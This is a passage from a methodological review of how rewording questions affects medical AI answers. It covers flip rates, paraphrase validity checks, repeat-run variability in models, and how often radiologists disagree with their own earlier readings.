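Rigid matching could also mis-score free-text answers about medical images, including those behind RoMed's recall scores. But it can't explain most flips on yes/no questions, because going from a clear "yes" to a clear "no" is a changed answer under any sensible scoring method.

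Unclear replies are the exception. *PSF-Med* gives the example "Yes, there is no pneumothorax", which a program that reads only the first word would record as "yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan dropped unclear replies, which prevents false flips. But models probably hedge most on difficult images, so dropping unclear replies may also make the models look more stable than they are.

Comparing answers by meaning avoids much of the problem. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) did this for two wordings of questions about patients' written records. Most models were nearly as accurate on one wording as on the other. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the best, gave answers with the same meaning 97.9% of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much weaker model, did so only 43.4% of the time, which crude scoring can't explain.

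### Several phrasings of each answer option

In many multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the option whose exact text it gives the highest probability. This puts an option in unfamiliar words at a disadvantage, even if the model has learned the fact. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, measured this by training small language models on the same documents in different words. They trained one model on English text and another on the same text after a program had translated it into Spanish and back. Under standard scoring, the first model was ahead by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, and by 4.4 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

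Their remedy, ParaEval, gives every option several phrasings. A language model writes five paraphrases of each option, and the option's score is that of its most probable phrasing:

score of option i = maximum over j of log P(phrasing j of option i | question)

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. With this method, the gap shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and the second model led by 1.3 points on HellaSwag. This is good evidence that the wording of the options can create a difference of a few points between models trained on the same facts.

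Another of their results is weaker than it looks because the test favored the correct option. When they paraphrased only that option, accuracy on ARC rose by about 8 to 14 points, and they conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing. But this gave the correct option six chances to score highly, while each wrong one had only one. If the scores were random, the correct answer to a four-option question would score highest six times out of nine instead of one time in four. When Janeiro and colleagues paraphrased every option, their models' accuracy changed by between −3.1 and +4.3 points.

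The effect could matter on medical image benchmarks with long answer options, if the program scores them by probability. It hardly applies to "yes" and "no" answers. Researchers also cannot simply credit a model with its best result across several wordings of a question, because someone who tosses a coin for each of four wordings of a yes/no question will be right at least once 94% of the time. ParaEval avoids this problem by using the best phrasing of the wrong options too.

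### A study of medical exam questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reaches the harsher conclusion that medical language models aren't inherently safe, because minor changes in phrasing can produce harmful advice. Alkaeed tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, on 100 text questions from the medical exam benchmark MedMCQA, using the original wording, versions with synonyms swapped in, and versions with restructured sentences.

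The paper reports that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95% after restructuring. These figures match the response rates in its results table, but the paper defines response rate as the share of replies that were valid, not the share that were correct. That rate fell by 2 to 3 points with synonyms and by 5 to 6 points with restructured sentences. The response rates are also puzzling, because a share of 100 replies should be a whole percentage and the table gives figures such as 99.23%.

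The examples mix real failures with harmless ones. In one, the model gave the right diagnosis but changed the labels in the required data format. In another, it switched from a chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs, which would be a serious error. The study's paraphrases are also flawed, with one synonym pair replacing "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. The results are therefore weak evidence about how wording affects medical knowledge.

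### Pairs that only look equivalent

Some faulty pairs are harder to spot than that one. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" are both about the same finding, and a doctor might ask either. The table shows the correct answers for three kinds of film.

| What the film shows | "Is there a pneumothorax?" | "Can a pneumothorax be ruled out?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly a pneumothorax | Yes | No |
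| Clearly no pneumothorax | No | Yes |
| Too unclear to tell | A matter of judgement | No |

Reversing the expected answer for such inverted pairs prevents false flips on clear films, but not always on unclear ones. A careful reader of an unclear film could answer "no" to both questions, because there is no convincing sign of a pneumothorax but one can't be excluded either.

*PSF-Med* discusses another pair, "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" Radiologists usually call a rounded spot in the lung a nodule if it is up to 3 centimetres across and a mass if it is larger, so for a 2-centimetre spot the correct answers are "no" and "yes". A "yes" to "could" also requires less certainty than a "yes" to "is", so the answers might differ even if both questions used the same noun. Sadanandan and Behzadan present this as a case in which the image allows several interpretations.

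### Checking that two questions mean the same

The most direct way to check a pair of questions is to look for a counterexample, an image for which the two have different correct answers. The 2-centimetre spot is a counterexample for the mass and nodule pair. Finding counterexamples often takes medical knowledge, so clinicians should do at least part of the checking. They should not see the models' answers while they do it, since a surprising flip might tempt them to judge the pair a bad paraphrase.

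Automatic similarity scores are a poor way to check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Adding "no" to a sentence barely changes its text but reverses its meaning, and Alkaeed concedes that such scores can miss negation, timing and disease stage. In *PSF-Med*, the average similarity was 0.966 for pairs where the model's answer flipped and 0.969 for pairs where it didn't, so the score barely helps identify risky pairs.

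Studies outside medicine give some idea of how often AI-written paraphrases are wrong. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to reword the instructions for two sets of language tasks. Human checkers rejected 10% of about 2,400 rewordings in one set and 16% of about 2,600 in the other.

Paraphrases written by newer models still need checking. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people assess 4,452 paraphrases from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared their verdicts with those of automatic filters. When a filter accepted a paraphrase, people agreed 93% of the time for changes to a more formal style, 67% for synonyms and 43% for switches between active and passive voice. People could also reject a paraphrase for sounding unnatural or for changing more than the instructions allowed, so fewer paraphrases changed the meaning than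 these figures suggest.

Many researchers now use a second AI model to check the first one's judgement. In *PSF-Med*, the two models agreed on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%). The verdicts therefore don't depend much on which of the two models gives them, but they could still be wrong, because both models may have learned the same loose usage from similar text.

How much the 91.6% agreement tells us also depends on how many pairs the judges accept. If each judge accepted 95% of pairs at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so 91.6% would be barely better than chance. If each accepted 65%, they would agree only 54.5% of the time by chance, and 91.6% would be much better. The paper doesn't say whether the 500 pairs came from all the candidates or only from those the first judge had accepted. If the first judge had accepted all 500, then the second rejected 42 of them, or 8.4%.

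An error rate of that size would matter for the most stable models. Suppose 8.4% of pairs are faulty, and the correct answers to the two questions differ on half the films paired with them. A model that answers everything correctly would then flip on 4.2% of pairs. The flip rates in the April version of *PSF-Med* run from 3% to 37%, so faulty pairs could explain much of the lowest rates but little of the highest.

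According to the paper, the first judge rejected 93.3% of the paraphrases that used negation, yet 16,714 of them remained. For both figures to be right, there would have to have been about 250,000 to begin with, more than all the paraphrases the project generated. One of the figures must be wrong, so it is unclear how many negated questions are still in the set.

The clinicians' later audit of 1,200 pairs is better evidence, but some doubt remains with longer questions. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that small changes to a patient description can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, and that no rewording is guaranteed to preserve the meaning.

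### Asking the same question twice

If a model that runs with some randomness answers "yes" to a question with probability p, two runs of the same question give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, that is 18%. For such a model, an 18% flip rate after rewording would not be evidence that the wording had any effect.

If rewording changes the probability of "yes" from p to q, the flip rate between the two wordings is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The table gives three examples, with flip rates in percent.

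| P(yes), original | P(yes), reworded | Flips, original asked twice | Flips, reworded question asked twice | Flips between the wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 18 | 42 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The flip rate between the wordings exceeds the average of the two repeat rates by exactly (p − q)². In the second row, rewording lowered the probability of "yes" by 20 points, but the excess is only 34 − 30 = 4 points. A fairly large effect can therefore produce a small excess.

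In SAIL Lab's test of GPT-5-mini on MIMIC-CXR, 7.5% of answers changed when the same question was repeated and 11.2% changed when it was reworded. If repeating the reworded questions would also change 7.5% of answers, the extra 3.7 points could mean that 3.7% of questions switched between a certain "yes" and a certain "no", or that the probability of "yes" shifted by about 19 percentage points on every question. Running each wording many times would distinguish these possibilities.

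Running a model without randomness removes random variation in its answers, but a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% may still flip to "no" after a change as small as an extra space. Comparing the probabilities would show whether "yes" fell from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%. It would also show a drop from 95% to 85%, which the flip rate leaves out because the answer stays the same.

Yang and colleagues compared random variation with the effect of wording in text-only medical cases. They used patient descriptions that Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues had altered in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) by changing the patient's gender or making the language more uncertain or colourful. They tested four kinds of change on three questions about care with two Llama models, giving 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the change affected the answers more than repeating the same prompt did, but in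 12 of those 14, the effect was no clearer than that of an ordinary paraphrase. Wording can therefore add variation beyond chance, and studies of other changes, such as the patient's gender, need to allow for it.

They also found that larger edits cause more flips. As the share of changed text rose from 5% to 60%, the smaller Llama model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Edit size may partly explain why synonyms cause fewer flips than other rewordings in *PSF-Med*, since swapping one term usually changes less text than rebuilding a sentence.

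### Repeat runs on medical images

Studies of medical images that report repeat runs find very different amounts of variation:

- *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones* covers hard deposits inside teeth. ChatGPT gave the same answer in every repetition for 62.5% of the X-rays, and Gemini did so for 37.5%.
- In *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts*, a study of mouth and jaw X-rays, two rounds with ChatGPT agreed almost perfectly. The kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.94. It was 0.87 for Grok and 0.79 for a third system, MANUS.
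- *Prompt Configurations for Multimodal Large Language Models in Diagnosing and Staging Osteonecrosis* reports how well two runs agreed when four models graded hip disease on X-rays. On a scale where 1 means identical grades, agreement ranged from 0.29 to 0.76 with one type of prompt and from 0.96 to 0.98 with another.

The last result means that a baseline measured by repeating one prompt can't simply be applied to another. Random variation can also change a score. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared each model's first answer with its most common answer over several runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 46 of 94 cases right with its first answers and 52 with its most common answers over ten runs. Three other models showed no significant change.

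Strong models may vary much less on text. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each clinical decision to 12 models ten times, and 11 of them gave the same answer all ten times on at least half the cases.

However, a stable answer to one wording doesn't guarantee the same answer to another. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that ranked genes almost identically each time they received the same prompt, but differently when the wording changed. The two prompts also differed slightly in emphasis, so wording alone doesn't explain the whole effect. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* calls agreement across runs of one prompt "repeatability" and agreement across different prompts "reproducibility".

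Few tests seem to measure both how often answers change when a question is reworded and how often they change when the same question is repeated, using the same medical images. SAIL Lab's test is the clearest, but it covers only one model. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often answers changed when their pathology questions were repeated word for word. If their models ran with any randomness, part of the 8% to 23% of answers that changed with rewording could be due to chance.

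### How often radiologists change their minds

Radiologists don't always agree with themselves either. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 CT scans of the lungs twice and decided each time whether the lung tissue was normal. They changed their decisions on 11, 14, 15 and 21 of the scans, or 17% to 32%. The true rates are uncertain because the agreement scores (kappas) reported with these counts are too high to match them and would fit changes of roughly 9% to 26%.

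Readers changed their readings less often on chest X-rays of children who lived with tuberculosis patients. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays*, three readers agreed with their own earlier readings 95.5%, 84% and 94.7% of the time, so they changed between 4.5% and 16% of their readings.

Many flip rates for medical models fall within these ranges. MedGemma-27B, for example, flipped on 6% to 14% of pairs in SAIL Lab's August results. A model that changes one answer in ten is therefore not clearly less stable than a radiologist. But the comparison is loose, because the readers saw different images and answered different questions from the models. They also read the images on separate occasions without a change in wording, so their figures correspond to a model's repeat rate.

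No published study appears to have tested whether clinicians change their answers when a question about the same medical image is reworded. VQA-RAD is the closest example, but a second trainee answered the reworded question. In the MedPerturb study, Gourabathina and colleagues had 36 medical students read altered patient descriptions without images. They made sure that no student saw two versions of the same case, so their data can't show how often one person changes an answer.

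A direct test of how wording affects people would have radiologists read the same films twice, several weeks apart. On the second occasion, half the questions would be reworded and half would stay the same. Researchers would then compare how often answers changed in each half. To reliably detect a rise from 10% to 15% in changed answers, they would need nearly 700 repeated readings in each half.
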